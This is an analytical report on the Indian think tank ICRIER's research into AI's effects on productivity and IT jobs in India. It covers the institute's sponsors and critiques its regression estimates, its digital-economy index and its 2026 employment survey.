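# ICRIER's research on AI adoption, regulation and governance in India

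## ICRIER, its AI work and its funders

The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER) is an economic think tank in New Delhi. Since 2020, its researchers have estimated how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the productivity of Indian firms, surveyed the information technology (IT) industry about AI and jobs, and advised the government on how to spread and regulate the technology. *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of software developers in India at nearly five million. Many of them write the kind of routine code that generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images on request) now produces quickly, so the effect of AI on jobs matters a great deal to the country. Technology companies and the IT industry's trade association supported much of ICRIER's work on these questions, and its other customers include government ministries.

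K. B. Lall, the first chairman, founded ICRIER in 1981 with a group of leading Indian economists. Lall thought India needed an analytical approach to its economic relations with other countries, according to ICRIER's *Economic Performance, Power Potential and Global Governance*. ICRIER's *About Us* gives the original goal as advice on dealing with economic shocks from abroad. The remit has since widened considerably, and ICRIER's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) covers food prices, land ports, climate models and telecom licensing. ICRIER is legally a not-for-profit society and does research "on cost basis" for ministries, international organisations and foundations.

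Pramod Bhasin, the founder of the outsourcing company Genpact India, chairs ICRIER's board. Shekhar Aiyar, an economist who has advised the Bank of England, became director in 2025, as Indian Masterminds (2025) reported. Deepak Mishra's name recurs in the recent AI work. He spent two decades at the World Bank, was ICRIER's director in 2023–24 and is now a visiting professor at ICRIER.

ICRIER's contact with the government comes largely through work it does for it. When India held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2023, ICRIER staff prepared background papers for the finance and commerce ministries and helped run an expert group on development banks. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry on AI, then paid ICRIER to measure India's digital economy and project its output and employment to 2029–30. In the annual report, ICRIER refers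 to its "clients, especially the Government of India".

### Publications on AI

The main AI work, in order of date:

- July 2020: Rajat Kathuria, Mansi Kedia and Sashank Kapilavai publish *Implications of AI on the Indian Economy* (2020), which relates productivity growth in 1,553 firms to a proxy for their AI investment and adds interviews with thirteen AI companies.
- 2021: a follow-up study takes up the same question.
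- 2022: ICRIER and the technology investor Prosus set up the ICRIER Prosus Centre for Internet and Digital Economy (IPCIDE), the home of most of the later policy work.
- October 2025 to January 2026: IPCIDE holds four webinars on the ethics and governance of AI, and two further online events on jobs and on access to AI infrastructure.
- February 2026: Mishra and colleagues publish their jobs survey, with 651 respondents at IT firms in ten cities.
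- February 2026: Payal Malik and Nikita Jain publish a policy paper on AI and India's labour market.
- Early 2026: Shiva Kanwar draws the webinars together in a synthesis report on AI governance.
- May 2026: Mishra, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *State of India's Digital Economy, 2026*, rank countries on AI for the first time in that series.

AI was a side topic at IPCIDE before this burst. In 2023–24 the centre held a conference on AI in schools, and its researchers wrote newspaper articles on AI and competition. Most of the centre's events reported in ICRIER's *Newsletter* (2026), which covers September 2025 to April 2026, involved AI.

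Kathuria and colleagues base the 2020 report on the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, electricity, the computer and the internet. The idea recurs in the later work. A technology of this kind spreads through the whole economy, keeps changing as it spreads, and prompts further innovation in the industries that adopt it. Its economic benefits tend to come late. A firm that buys computers has to train or hire people and reorganize its work around the machines, which draws resources away from production. National statistics also capture the technology fully only once it is in wide use. A weak early estimate of AI's benefits is therefore compatible with large benefits later. This is a reasonable reading of history, but it makes the theory hard to refute in the early years.

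Mishra and colleagues also argue from the same history that earlier general-purpose technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. They expect AI to do the same as higher productivity lowers prices and raises demand. This is an argument by analogy, and a survey taken three years after the launch of ChatGPT can show what firms have done so far but cannot test the long-run part of the claim.

### The digital economy reports

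IPCIDE's flagship publication is its annual *State of India's Digital Economy* report, which began in 2023. The reports score countries on how well they connect people, harness digital technology, innovate, protect users and sustain the environment (the initials spell CHIPS). For the 2026 edition, Mishra, Reddy and colleagues used 58 indicators and widened the sample from 32 countries to 71. They also combined the 15 indicators that concern AI into a separate AI index. These indicators include computing capacity, AI talent, private investment, research, open-source models, public trust and the number of AI users.

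India ranks fourth on the AI index with a score of 37.1, close behind Singapore but well below China (48.6) and far below the United States (89.5). This result depends heavily on ICRIER's decision to give equal weight to scale, which favours countries with large populations, and intensity, meaning how digitalised the average user is. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) bases its AI Preparedness Index mostly on per-person measures and ranks India 71st of 174.

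The gap between the two rankings became a public quarrel at Davos in January 2026. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, placed India in a second tier of AI readiness, and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, disputed the method on the same panel. Mishra, Reddy and colleagues side with the minister and devote a full box to the faults of the IMF index. ICRIER's *State of India's Digital Economy (SIDE) Report, 2025* (2025) had already made the same complaint about the IMF and other global indices, so they were not simply following his lead. But the two indices measure different things. A country of 1.4 billion people will have many AI users and engineers even if the typical firm uses little AI, so a high rank for scale and a low one for intensity can both be right.

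The authors describe the AI index as a recombination of existing AI indices and say it does not offer entirely new evidence. They also warn that many of its indicators measure inputs, such as patents, skills and startup funding, rather than outcomes such as productivity or exports. India's rise from eighth to fifth place in the overall digital ranking is partly due to changes in method. The wider sample raised India's scores on measures such as download speed, and gaps in the data led the authors to drop some indicators on the gender divide and financial technology, where India had done worse than its top-ranked peers. The AI index shows that India has a large share of the world's AI users, about a fifth by the authors' estimate. But it provides little evidence on whether Indian firms gain from using AI, which is the question behind the productivity studies and the jobs survey.

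### The Indian setting

Besides MeitY, the most important government body here is NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. In 2018 it wrote the discussion paper *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. Amitabh Kant, then its chief executive, wrote the foreword to ICRIER's 2020 productivity report, in which he described the strategy as a plan for inclusive growth that would also make India a preferred place to build AI products. The main public programme is now the IndiaAI Mission, which funds computing capacity, datasets, models and skills. Abhishek Singh, a former head of the mission, was scheduled to give the keynote at ICRIER's *IPCIDE Annual Conference 2026* (2026), where Mishra presented the new digital economy report.

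IPCIDE timed its webinars to lead up to the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. In the Press Information Bureau's *AI* (2026), a backgrounder issued that month, the government counted India in "the first group of AI-ready nations". NatStrat, a think tank on strategic affairs, was less positive. Its *India's AI Gambit* (2026) argued that major powers were pushing AI towards scientific discovery and strategic dominance, while India's strategy remained centred on social inclusion. The emphasis on putting AI to use has continued since the summit. When calls to slow AI development grew in the autumn, analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought that adopting AI more widely and managing the consequences were more immediate concerns for a country not yet at the frontier. ICRIER's choice of subjects fits that view, as its economists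 write much more about firms, workers and access than about the dangers of the most advanced models.

People debating AI in India also borrow the idea of digital public infrastructure from payments and identity. The term covers shared digital systems for identity, payments or data that the state builds or backs and that private services can use. Examples include Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts. NCAER (2026), another Delhi economic research institute, describes India Stack as a unified set of open interfaces through which other software can connect to such systems. A lender can check a customer's identity through Aadhaar and collect repayments through UPI without building either.

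Applied to AI, the idea is that startups could similarly use shared computing power and data without having to own them. IPCIDE devoted one of its January 2026 events to this proposal. A few months earlier, the government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser had published a chapter on digital public infrastructure for AI in its magazine, *Vigyan Dhara* (2025).

### Sponsors and safeguards

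Google and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's IT industry, sponsored the 2020 productivity report. Prosus has funded IPCIDE since April 2022, initially for three years, and ICRIER has since announced a three-year renewal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported the 2026 jobs survey. In their acknowledgements, Mishra and colleagues thank OpenAI for its "support" without naming a sum, and write that the idea for the study came from discussions with Pragya Misra and Aaron Chatterji of OpenAI in January 2025, ten months before the fieldwork began.

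These sponsors had close ties to the research. Kathuria and colleagues thank the teams at Google and NASSCOM for "continuous support and guidance in helping shape the study". IPCIDE's advisory board includes the managing director of Prosus in India and R. Chandrashekhar, who has been both the senior civil servant at MeitY and the president of NASSCOM. For the jobs survey, staff of NASSCOM, Infosys and Genpact (the company Bhasin founded) advised on the pilot questionnaire. Debjani Ghosh, listed at NASSCOM in ICRIER's 2023–24 annual report, had moved to NITI Aayog by the time of the survey and commented on the draft. Some of this is hard to avoid, because a researcher who wants to know how IT firms use AI needs their cooperation. But it means that a fairly small circle of people helps to pay for the research, supplies its information and receives its advice.

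ICRIER sets out its safeguards in a disclaimer that hardly changed between the 2020 and 2026 reports. According to the disclaimer, the opinions are the authors' alone, and dealings with industry sponsors have been "transparent and conducted in an open, honest and independent manner". ICRIER says it refuses corporate money that comes with a mandate outside its own research agenda and does no research focused on a sponsor's specific product or service. It also says that accepting a sponsor's money does not mean endorsing the sponsor's views.

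The rule about products is the easiest to check, and it would stop OpenAI from paying for a study of ChatGPT. A study of generative AI and employment is allowed, although OpenAI sells generative AI and has an interest in whether people blame the technology for lost jobs. The rule about mandates is a weaker safeguard, because a question can suit both the think tank and the sponsor. ICRIER had good reason to study AI's effect on Indian IT jobs, but OpenAI, which helped to think of the subject, would also welcome a reassuring answer.

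Disclosure helps readers see where to look for bias, and a published method lets them check for it. The jobs survey does reasonably well on this count. Mishra and colleagues print their questionnaire, and they report slower entry-level hiring, a result that an AI company would be unlikely to advertise. But a sponsor can also affect what a country knows about AI by choosing which studies to fund, even without changing any results. To judge that influence, readers would need to know which projects ICRIER wanted to do but could not fund, and a disclaimer on a finished study does not provide that information.

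ICRIER's own pay rules may add to the problem. In 2023–24 Mishra, as director, introduced variable pay for staff, tied to "project generation, execution quality and timeliness". Mishra credits the change with higher productivity and fewer departures, but it also gives researchers a reason to prefer questions that a client will pay for. That client may be a ministry as easily as a company. MeitY has been a customer of ICRIER, which also assesses the ministry's AI policy.

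Funding disclosures also need to accompany the findings when other organisations circulate them. In August 2020 the Employees' Provident Fund Organisation (EPFO), a pension body under the labour ministry, sent the productivity report to all its officers. The covering letter introduced it as a NASSCOM publication, praised the association at some length, and listed the headline estimates without the report's caveat that it had no direct measure of AI use in firms. The letter mentions neither Google's sponsorship nor ICRIER.

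## Estimates of AI's effect on productivity from company accounts

The estimates that EPFO circulated come from a regression on the accounts of Indian companies. Kathuria and colleagues had no data on which firms used AI, so they used software spending as a stand-in and looked for faster productivity growth where that spending was higher. They found a small positive effect and converted it into a gain of $67.25 billion for the Indian economy. An arithmetical error in the conversion makes this figure about a hundred times too large. The regression also has problems that leave open whether AI raised any firm's productivity.

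### How the regression works

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of inputs does not explain. If a factory makes 3% more goods with the same workers, machines and materials, its total factor productivity has risen by 3%. Economists calculate its growth as a residual, by subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and other inputs from the growth of output. They attribute the rest to better technology, better management and anything else they have not measured.

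Kathuria and colleagues chose this measure because a general-purpose technology changes how a firm organises its work. They give the example of Ford's assembly line, which raised output by more than the workers and machines alone could account for. In 2018, the consultancy Accenture had instead modelled AI as a new factor of production, a hybrid of labour and capital.

The main explanatory variable is AI intensity, a firm's AI investment in a given year divided by its sales. Kathuria and colleagues measured AI investment as spending on software, databases and computer machinery, although their formal definition of the variable mentions only software. They argue that AI algorithms are essentially software that runs on suitable computers, so a firm that invests in computing already has much of the infrastructure and skill that AI requires. They left out other electronic hardware because it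 has many uses unrelated to AI. They call the result "perhaps the best proxy" but accept that it may not measure AI accurately.

The regression equation is:

TFPGᵢⱼₜ = α + β₁Sizeᵢⱼₜ + β₂DisembodiedTechᵢⱼₜ + β₃AIintᵢⱼₜ + β₄ADVintᵢⱼₜ + β₅Sectorⱼ + β₆Yearₜ + ε

TFPG is the growth of total factor productivity for firm i in industry j and year t. Size is the firm's assets other than software, DisembodiedTech is its spending on royalties and technical know-how as a share of sales, and ADVint is its advertising as a share of sales. The Sector and Year terms account for differences between industries and between years, α is a constant and ε is the error. β₃, the coefficient of interest, is the change in productivity growth associated with one more unit of AI intensity.

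The data come from Prowess, a database of company accounts, and cover 1,553 manufacturing and services firms from 2007–08 to 2016–17. The sample includes only firms that had invested in software, so they are not compared with firms that had not.

Kathuria and colleagues describe the model as a fixed-effects regression. A firm fixed effect is a separate constant for each firm, which removes the influence of anything about the firm that stays the same over the period, such as its location or a long tradition of good management. The estimate then rests on changes within each firm. The constant does not remove the influence of things that change, such as a new chief executive or a surge in orders. It is also unclear whether the model contains firm effects. A firm's industry normally stays the same, so a constant for each firm would ordinarily absorb the industry effects. Yet Kathuria and colleagues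 report that most of the industry effects are significant, which suggests that they removed lasting differences between industries but not between firms.

A more serious problem is that the productivity data do not distinguish between firms in the same industry. Kathuria and colleagues took growth figures from the Reserve Bank of India's KLEMS database, which has one figure per industry per year, and gave every firm the figure for its industry. A carmaker that spent heavily on software therefore has the same productivity growth in the data as a rival that spent almost nothing. The regression can show whether firms spend more on software when their industry is doing well, but not whether a firm that buys software becomes more productive than its competitors. The 1,553 firms also share at most 260 separate productivity figures, one for each of 26 industries in each of ten years, and the figures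 for the last year are extrapolated. Kathuria and colleagues mention no adjustment for this repetition, so they probably overstate the statistical significance of their results.

### From 0.05% to 2.5% of GDP

The estimated coefficient on AI intensity is 0.0005, with a t-value of 2.34 (about 2 is the usual threshold for significance). Productivity growth in the sample averaged 0.5% a year, so one more unit of AI intensity would raise it to 0.55%. The headline findings give this increase as "0.05%", but strictly it is 0.05 percentage points. ICRIER's abstract for *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for the Indian Economy*, a study with the same design and period, also reports a positive effect, marginally higher for services firms.

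A one-unit increase in AI intensity is very large, however. AI intensity is the ratio of software spending to sales, so a firm that raises it by one unit spends an extra amount equal to its entire annual sales on software. The sample average was 0.029, or about 3% of sales, and no manufacturing firm reached 1. If every firm in India raised its AI intensity by one unit, the extra spending would exceed the country's GDP, because firms' combined sales include what they sell to one another.

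The average also includes some extreme values. One business services firm had an AI intensity of 110 in one year, meaning that it invested 110 times its sales. If all 1,553 firms appear in all ten years, this one observation accounts for about 70% of the total variation in AI intensity. The coefficient may therefore depend heavily on how much productivity in business services grew that year. Kathuria and colleagues do not report a result that excludes the extreme values.

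To convert the coefficient into a dollar figure, the researchers ran a second regression, on industry data, to estimate how much output grows when productivity grows. They obtained a factor of 0.5 and applied it to India's 2017–18 GDP of $2,690 billion, but did not report the regression results. In standard growth accounting, an extra percentage point of productivity growth adds a full point to output growth if inputs stay the same, so the factor of 0.5 needs more explanation than they give.

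Multiplying GDP by 0.5 and by 0.05 gives exactly the published gain of $67.25 billion. But 0.05% is 0.0005, so someone seems to have dropped the percent sign. The footnote meant to explain the calculation starts from a third number, 0.01, and its result does not match the published figure.

| Starting figure | Calculation | Gain from one more unit of AI intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, which reproduces the headline | 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,690 billion | $67.25 billion (2.5% of GDP) |
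| 0.01, from the footnote | 0.01 × 0.5 × $2,690 billion | $13.45 billion (0.5% of GDP) |
| 0.0005, the estimated coefficient | 0.0005 × 0.5 × $2,690 billion | $0.67 billion (0.025% of GDP) |

The estimate for the government's planned AI programme contains a further mistake. The finance ministry had approved Rs 7,000 crore (70 billion rupees, or roughly $1 billion at the time) for NITI Aayog to spend on AI. Kathuria and colleagues write that this would lead to "an approximate 1.3 times increase in AI intensity" and bring benefits of $85.77 billion, or 3.2% of GDP. They do not explain how they derived the 1.3 from the budget. The benefit is 1.275 times $67.25 billion, their estimate for a one-unit rise in AI intensity, so they evidently treated a 1.3-fold rise in the ratio as a rise of about 1.3 units.

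If average intensity rises 1.3-fold from 0.029, it reaches about 0.038, an increase of less than 0.01 units, and the estimated coefficient then implies a gain of about $6 million. If "1.3 times increase" instead means an addition of 130%, the gain is about $25 million. Both figures are tiny compared with the cost of the programme. They remove the numerical case for the programme that the report appeared to offer, but they do not show that the programme would have been a waste, because the regression is too weak to support a forecast in either direction.

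### Cause and effect

Even a correctly converted coefficient would not show that AI caused the growth. Firms in a booming industry have more money for software and more reason to buy it. Constant industry effects and year effects do not account for a boom in one industry at a particular time. The ratio used to measure AI intensity also rises when a firm's sales collapse, even if the firm buys no extra software.

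Kathuria and colleagues argue that their additional control variables help to check for omitted causes. In a footnote to the second regression, they also take the lack of correlation between predicted values and residuals as "ruling out any endogeneity", the term for problems of this kind. But the standard method of fitting a regression always makes that correlation zero, so the check would give the same result even if growth caused the spending.

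The proxy for AI intensity counts payroll systems as well as fraud-detection models, and most software that Indian firms bought between 2007 and 2017 had little to do with AI. Kathuria and colleagues found no upward trend in AI intensity over the decade, which they read as a sign that AI had not yet spread far in India. If so, readers can learn little about AI from the coefficient, because the firms were using so little of it. The data also end more than five years before the launch of ChatGPT.

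The paper warns that early estimates need care because data on AI adoption are incomplete, and that indirect effects make a general-purpose technology hard to measure. Its epilogue adds that the analysis was finished before Covid-19 and that the estimates will need revisiting. The paper still concludes that its results "unambiguously establish" a link between the use of AI and faster growth, but its caveats are more persuasive than this conclusion.

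### Interviews with thirteen AI companies

Unlike the regression, the interviews deal with actual AI products. Kathuria and colleagues spoke to thirteen Indian companies that develop AI for customers in fields such as farming, banking, health care and policing. Most were young firms with 11 to 50 employees. The researchers asked what a company needs to build and sell AI, and grouped the answers into the skills to choose and set up a technology, the ability to produce and improve it, and links with universities, investors and other firms.

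Many of the companies had trouble finding people with the right skills. Aspiring Minds, which makes software for assessing job applicants, trained its own researchers, though the medical-imaging firm Artelus had no major difficulty hiring. Data were also scarce, especially for companies that relied on public sources. Vassar Labs, which advises governments on water and farming, installed its own sensors to collect the data it needed. Several companies wanted to expand but found that customers were slow to adopt AI, which is one practical reason why a regression on data from those years would show little effect on productivity.

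The reported gains on individual tasks were large:

- Nebulaa cut the time for testing grain quality from 30 minutes to almost nothing, and the cost from Rs 800 to Rs 200.
- Genesis AI reduced the time for processing documents from a day to 20 minutes.
- Customers of Aspiring Minds shortened large hiring rounds from three months to about a week.
- Gyan Data brought defect rates in foundries down from 5% to nearly zero.
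- DataGlen raised the output of solar panels by 7–10%.

These figures come from companies with a product to sell, and Kathuria and colleagues report no independent measurements or comparison groups. Vassar Labs made the most ambitious claim, crediting its application with helping to raise groundwater by two metres in parts of Andhra Pradesh despite a weak monsoon. This claim is the hardest to accept without such evidence because many other things affect a water table. A large saving on one task may also add little to a firm's overall productivity if the task is a small part of its costs.

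Most of the companies reported no effect on jobs so far. VideoKen, which indexes training videos, and vPhrase, which writes reports from data, thought their products might replace some work in future. DataGlen and Artelus said theirs added to workers' skills. According to the paper, most of these applications were small in scale, and nobody knew whether wider use would affect work differently.

### The 2021 follow-up

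A year later, Kedia and Sekhani (2021) of ICRIER repeated the regression on larger companies. *Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Indian Economy* used data from 2010 to 2020 on 311 of the top 500 firms on the Bombay Stock Exchange. The researchers thought the earlier estimate was low because most small and medium-sized Indian firms had digitised so little. Large listed companies can afford the technology and skilled staff, and are more alike in size and capability. Their results were therefore meant to show what the rest of Indian industry might gain from AI.

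The new coefficient was 0.0032, about six times the old one, with a t-value of 3.11. Kedia and Sekhani report it as a 0.3% rise in productivity growth for each unit of AI intensity, and this time they do not convert it into dollars. The effect is still very small at realistic levels of spending. AI intensity averaged 0.015 among the 311 firms, so a typical firm's entire software budget would be associated with about 0.005 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

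Kedia and Sekhani attribute the larger coefficient to adoption by bigger, well-capitalised firms. This is possible, but they also moved the period forward by three years and added research and development spending to the equation, either of which could have affected the coefficient. They again used industry-level productivity growth, so they could not observe whether large firms gained more from software than small ones in the same industry. The follow-up therefore only weakly supports the idea that smaller firms would benefit if they caught up.

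The authors are more careful about the size of the effect than the 2020 report was. They say the estimates are "best treated as an order of magnitude" and that a more detailed answer would need a better measure of AI in firms. They also write that most AI in use in Indian industry was still simple machine learning, because more complex systems were expensive and rare. That was a fair description in 2021, and it limits what can be learned from either study about generative AI.

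The paper also includes case studies on the value of open government data. In one, the startup Samajh.AI used cameras to read number plates at toll plazas and eliminated waits of seven to ten minutes. Another covers the India Urban Data Exchange, a platform cities use to share data. Only one of the solutions developed on it so far used AI.

### The IMF's simulations

More recent IMF work starts from what AI can do in each kind of job instead of from past spending on software. *Business Growth and Innovation Can Boost India's Productivity* (Finger and Suphaphiphat, 2026) cites staff simulations in which AI adds about 0.3 to 3 percentage points to total factor productivity over ten years in emerging Asia, which includes India. The simulations appear to use the method of an IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025).

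Cerutti and colleagues assume a productivity gain for the United States of 1.5% over ten years in a low scenario and 4.3% in a high one. They scale this gain for each region by exposure (the share of workers in jobs that AI is likely to affect) and preparedness (a score for things such as digital infrastructure and skills). Emerging Asia scores 0.50 on preparedness, compared with 0.77 for the United States. Its exposure is 18% in the sector that includes farming and most manufacturing, but 72% in AI-intensive industries such as finance and telecommunications.

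With these numbers, the formula gives a gain of about 0.3% for farming and manufacturing in the low scenario and about 3% for AI-intensive industries in the high one, so the IMF's wide range seems to reflect differences between sectors as well as between scenarios. For emerging Asia's whole economy, the formula gives a gain of roughly 0.5% to 1.5% over the decade. GDP rises by more, between 1.0% and 3.0%, partly because higher productivity encourages investment.

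ICRIER's headline gain of 2.5% of GDP "in the immediate term" is close to the IMF's optimistic result for a full ten years, while the corrected figure of 0.025% is far below even the IMF's low scenario. This comparison is not a real test of either estimate, because ICRIER's concerns software spending before 2017 and the IMF's concerns future generative AI. The IMF's results also depend mostly on assumptions. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, expects AI to take over 4.6% of tasks profitably in the United States within ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the share at about 30% in developed countries. The resulting productivity gains are 0.7% and 6.8%, and neither figure draws on data from Indian firms.

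Cerutti and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts. The scenarios leave out the organisational difficulties of using AI and the slowdown that can come early in adopting a new technology. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, model such a slowdown and find that emerging economies adopt AI later and at first grow more slowly as capital becomes more expensive. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, study short-run effects across 56 economies and 16 industries. They too trace the differences between countries to exposure, the structure of production and preparedness.

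Productivity figures do not yet establish AI's effect. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in April 2026 that macroeconomic data did not yet reflect AI adoption, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). But better evidence on Indian firms should now be easier to collect. Finger and Suphaphiphat report that nearly 60% of them already use some form of AI, so researchers can ask firms about their use of it and compare the answers with each firm's productivity.

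## The 2026 survey of AI and jobs in IT firms

In an ICRIER survey conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, Mishra and colleagues asked people at IT companies how generative AI had affected hiring, team sizes and skills. Most reported less hiring, but they also reported rising demand for the occupations most exposed to AI. Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI mostly helps skilled technical workers and does not replace them. They are right that Indian IT employment did not collapse. The link between exposure and demand is much less certain, because it relies on managers' impressions and an unusual scoring rule.

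### Sample and questions

The survey team approached about 6,500 people and stopped after 651 responses, a rate of around 10%. The respondents came from 620 firms, since some large companies had respondents in several offices. The sample covers IT services, software products, outsourced business processes, engineering and research centres, and startups. Interviewers met 72% of the respondents in person and spoke to the rest online.

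Mishra and colleagues call the sample "broadly representative" in one place and "not fully representative" in another. They do not compare the people who answered with the 90% who did not, so it is hard to know whether firms doing well with AI were more willing to take part. About 17% of respondents worked at firms with fewer than 100 employees and 14% at firms with more than 10,000. Every response has the same weight, so the results describe the typical firm better than the typical worker.

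The hiring questions covered only the direction of change, not its size. A firm that hired five fewer graduates would give the same answer as one that hired five thousand fewer. The researchers kept the questions simple to get complete answers, and every respondent answered all of them. But they describe the slowdown in hiring as "modest", which these answers cannot show. They also write in their summary that "everyone has opinions, but we have the data", although much of the data is managers' opinions.

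### Hiring, teams and training

Asked how AI had changed the number of workers they were hiring, 65% of firms reported a decrease, 24% an increase and 11% no major change. Firms also reported how employment at each level had changed over the previous 24 months, whatever the cause. Entry-level employment had fallen in 55% of firms and risen in 35%. Mid-level employment had risen in 42% and fallen in 25%, and senior employment was unchanged in 82%.

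Large firms were less likely to have expanded their entry-level workforce. Only 20% of those with annual revenue of at least Rs 500 crore (5 billion rupees) had done so, compared with 35–41% in the smaller size groups. Since large firms employ far more people, an average weighted by headcount would probably look worse for new graduates. Respondents also named roles that AI was phasing out across the industry. Of about 595 usable answers, 227 mentioned data entry and clerical work, 105 manual testing and 95 entry-level programming.

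Mishra and colleagues point out that slower hiring need not mean fewer jobs. A firm that loses 100 people a year still grows if it cuts hiring from 120 to 105, but shrinks if it cuts hiring to 90. The survey cannot distinguish these cases because it had no question about changes in a firm's total employment. Mishra and colleagues therefore rely on official data when they state that employment in the sector kept growing.

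Respondents also chose the divisions of their firm that AI had affected most, 1,928 in all. In 38% of these, teams had become smaller while output had risen, and in only 11% was the reverse reported. The paper interprets this 3.5-to-1 ratio as a sign of higher productivity, which is fair if managers judged output correctly. But it also says the pattern is consistent with AI "acting as a labour-augmenting rather than a labour-displacing technology". One would expect to see smaller teams producing more if AI were displacing workers, so this result is not evidence against displacement.

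Only 4% of firms had given AI training to more than half their staff in the past year, and another 7% had trained between a quarter and a half. The trade association NASSCOM counted more than two million professionals with AI training, about a third of the industry's workforce, in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). Both figures could be right if the largest companies train the most. ICRIER also reports a shortage of qualified trainers, citing the 70% of firms that had trouble finding the right people, but the questionnaire option was "not finding enough people with necessary talent and skills" and did not mention trainers.

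### Exposure and demand

The report's central claim comes from a question about 14 occupations. Respondents rated each occupation's exposure to AI from 1 to 5 and then said whether AI had changed the demand for it. Mishra and colleagues averaged the answers for each occupation and plotted demand against exposure. Statisticians and mathematicians had the highest exposure, at 3.86, and human resources staff the lowest, at 2.34. The fitted line is:

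demand score = 0.3183 × exposure − 0.7176

An occupation one point higher on exposure scores about 0.32 higher on demand. The R² is 0.51, so differences in exposure account for about half the variation in demand scores. This is a fairly strong relationship for 14 data points, but eleven of the occupations have exposure scores between 2.75 and 3.39. The slope therefore depends heavily on the statisticians at one end and the human resources and legal staff at the other.

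The demand score counts "increased a lot" as 1.5, "increased a little" as 0.5, "remained the same" as 0 and "decreased" as −1. Suppose that 45% of firms say demand for an occupation has increased a lot and 55% say it has decreased:

(0.45 × 1.5) + (0.55 × −1) = +0.125

The occupation gets a positive score although most firms report a decrease. The rule can also produce a score that is too low. If 60% report a small increase, 30% a decrease and the rest no change, the score is zero. Both errors arise because respondents could distinguish large increases from small ones but had only one answer for a decrease. Mishra and colleagues publish the full spread of answers on exposure but only the averages on demand, so readers cannot recalculate the demand scores with other weights.

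The positive scores are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Demand rose for 12 of the 14 occupations by this measure, yet 65% of firms said AI had reduced their hiring. Average scores for changes in team size ranged from −0.15 to −0.70 on a scale from −2 to +2, so even the division with the highest score shrank slightly on average. The wording may explain part of this, because the questionnaire uses the term "relative demand", and a manager could want developers more than lawyers while hiring fewer of both.

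The questionnaire also does not define "exposure", which economists usually use to mean the overlap between a job's tasks and what AI can do. A manager may instead give statisticians a high score because they build AI systems, and demand for people who build AI has naturally grown. In that case, the chart provides little information about workers whose tasks AI can perform.

Mishra and colleagues concede in a footnote that companies may be applying AI to the tasks for which demand is rising fastest. If orders for mobile apps are booming, a firm will hire app developers and buy them AI tools, so hiring and AI use will rise together even if the tools create no jobs. A survey taken at one point in time cannot rule this out.

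The relationship between exposure and demand is positive in firms of every size, which is some evidence that it is not an accident of the sample. It is weakest in large firms, where the fitted demand score for an occupation with an exposure of 3 is about 0.05, compared with between 0.26 and 0.31 in the other groups.

### Profit centres, cost centres and falling prices

The finding surprised the authors, who had expected the most exposed workers to fare worst. Their explanation comes from discussions with industry experts. Software developers at an IT company mostly work in profit centres, whose output the company sells to clients. Human resources, legal and finance staff work in cost centres, which the company needs but cannot bill clients for. When AI makes everyone more productive, the company first cuts staff in cost centres and keeps its developers. Lower costs then reduce prices, clients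 order more, and the company hires more developers. In the long run, the authors expect headcount to grow in both kinds of centre.

The survey gives this account some support. Respondents most often named software development as a division affected by AI, and its teams shrank least. Quality assurance and research involve technical work but count as cost centres, and their teams shrank moderately. Across all ten divisions, teams shrank less in those named more often, with an R² of 0.35. With so few divisions, the relationship falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it almost disappears among small firms.

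The later steps depend on prices and clients' orders, which the survey did not measure. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 25% and competition forces the company to pass the whole saving on to clients, so prices fall by 20%. The company now needs 25% more orders to keep all its staff busy. If clients order only 10% more, it needs 12% fewer workers and its revenue falls by 12%. If they order 40% more, employment and revenue both rise by 12%. The elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly orders respond to price, determines whether higher productivity adds or removes jobs. Mishra and colleagues add that a monopolist might keep the savings as profit, in which case the extra demand would not arise.

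So far there is more evidence of the price cuts than of the extra orders. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) listed AI-led pressure on prices, economic uncertainty and geopolitical tension among the things holding back demand. A month later, IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) reported that analysts had moved the expected recovery to the financial year 2027–28. This does not refute the authors' argument, because lower prices may take time to attract new work.

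Mishra and colleagues expect AI to replace workers first and growth to come later. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the government's Economic Survey 2025-26, suggests the opposite order. According to the chapter, earlier waves of automation tended to help workers at first and to replace them only once the market was saturated. If AI follows that pattern, healthy employment in the early years is weak evidence about later employment.

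### Headcount in Indian IT

Mishra and colleagues measure total employment using the Periodic Labour Force Survey, an official household survey. It shows that employment in computer programming, consultancy and related activities rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. The baseline precedes ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the series ends before most firms had reorganised work around generative AI. The growth also includes part of the pandemic-era IT boom. ICPP, a research centre at Ashoka University, has used more recent rounds of the survey, up to 2025, to map job growth across India.

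ICRIER's researchers also examined the accounts of about 750 IT companies and found that wages rose from 37% of revenue in 2020–21 to 49% in 2024–25. They think firms were paying for more skilled staff. The rise is evidence against a collapse in employment, but it also casts some doubt on the idea that AI was already letting firms produce more with less labour, since a large effect of that kind would more likely have reduced wages as a share of revenue.

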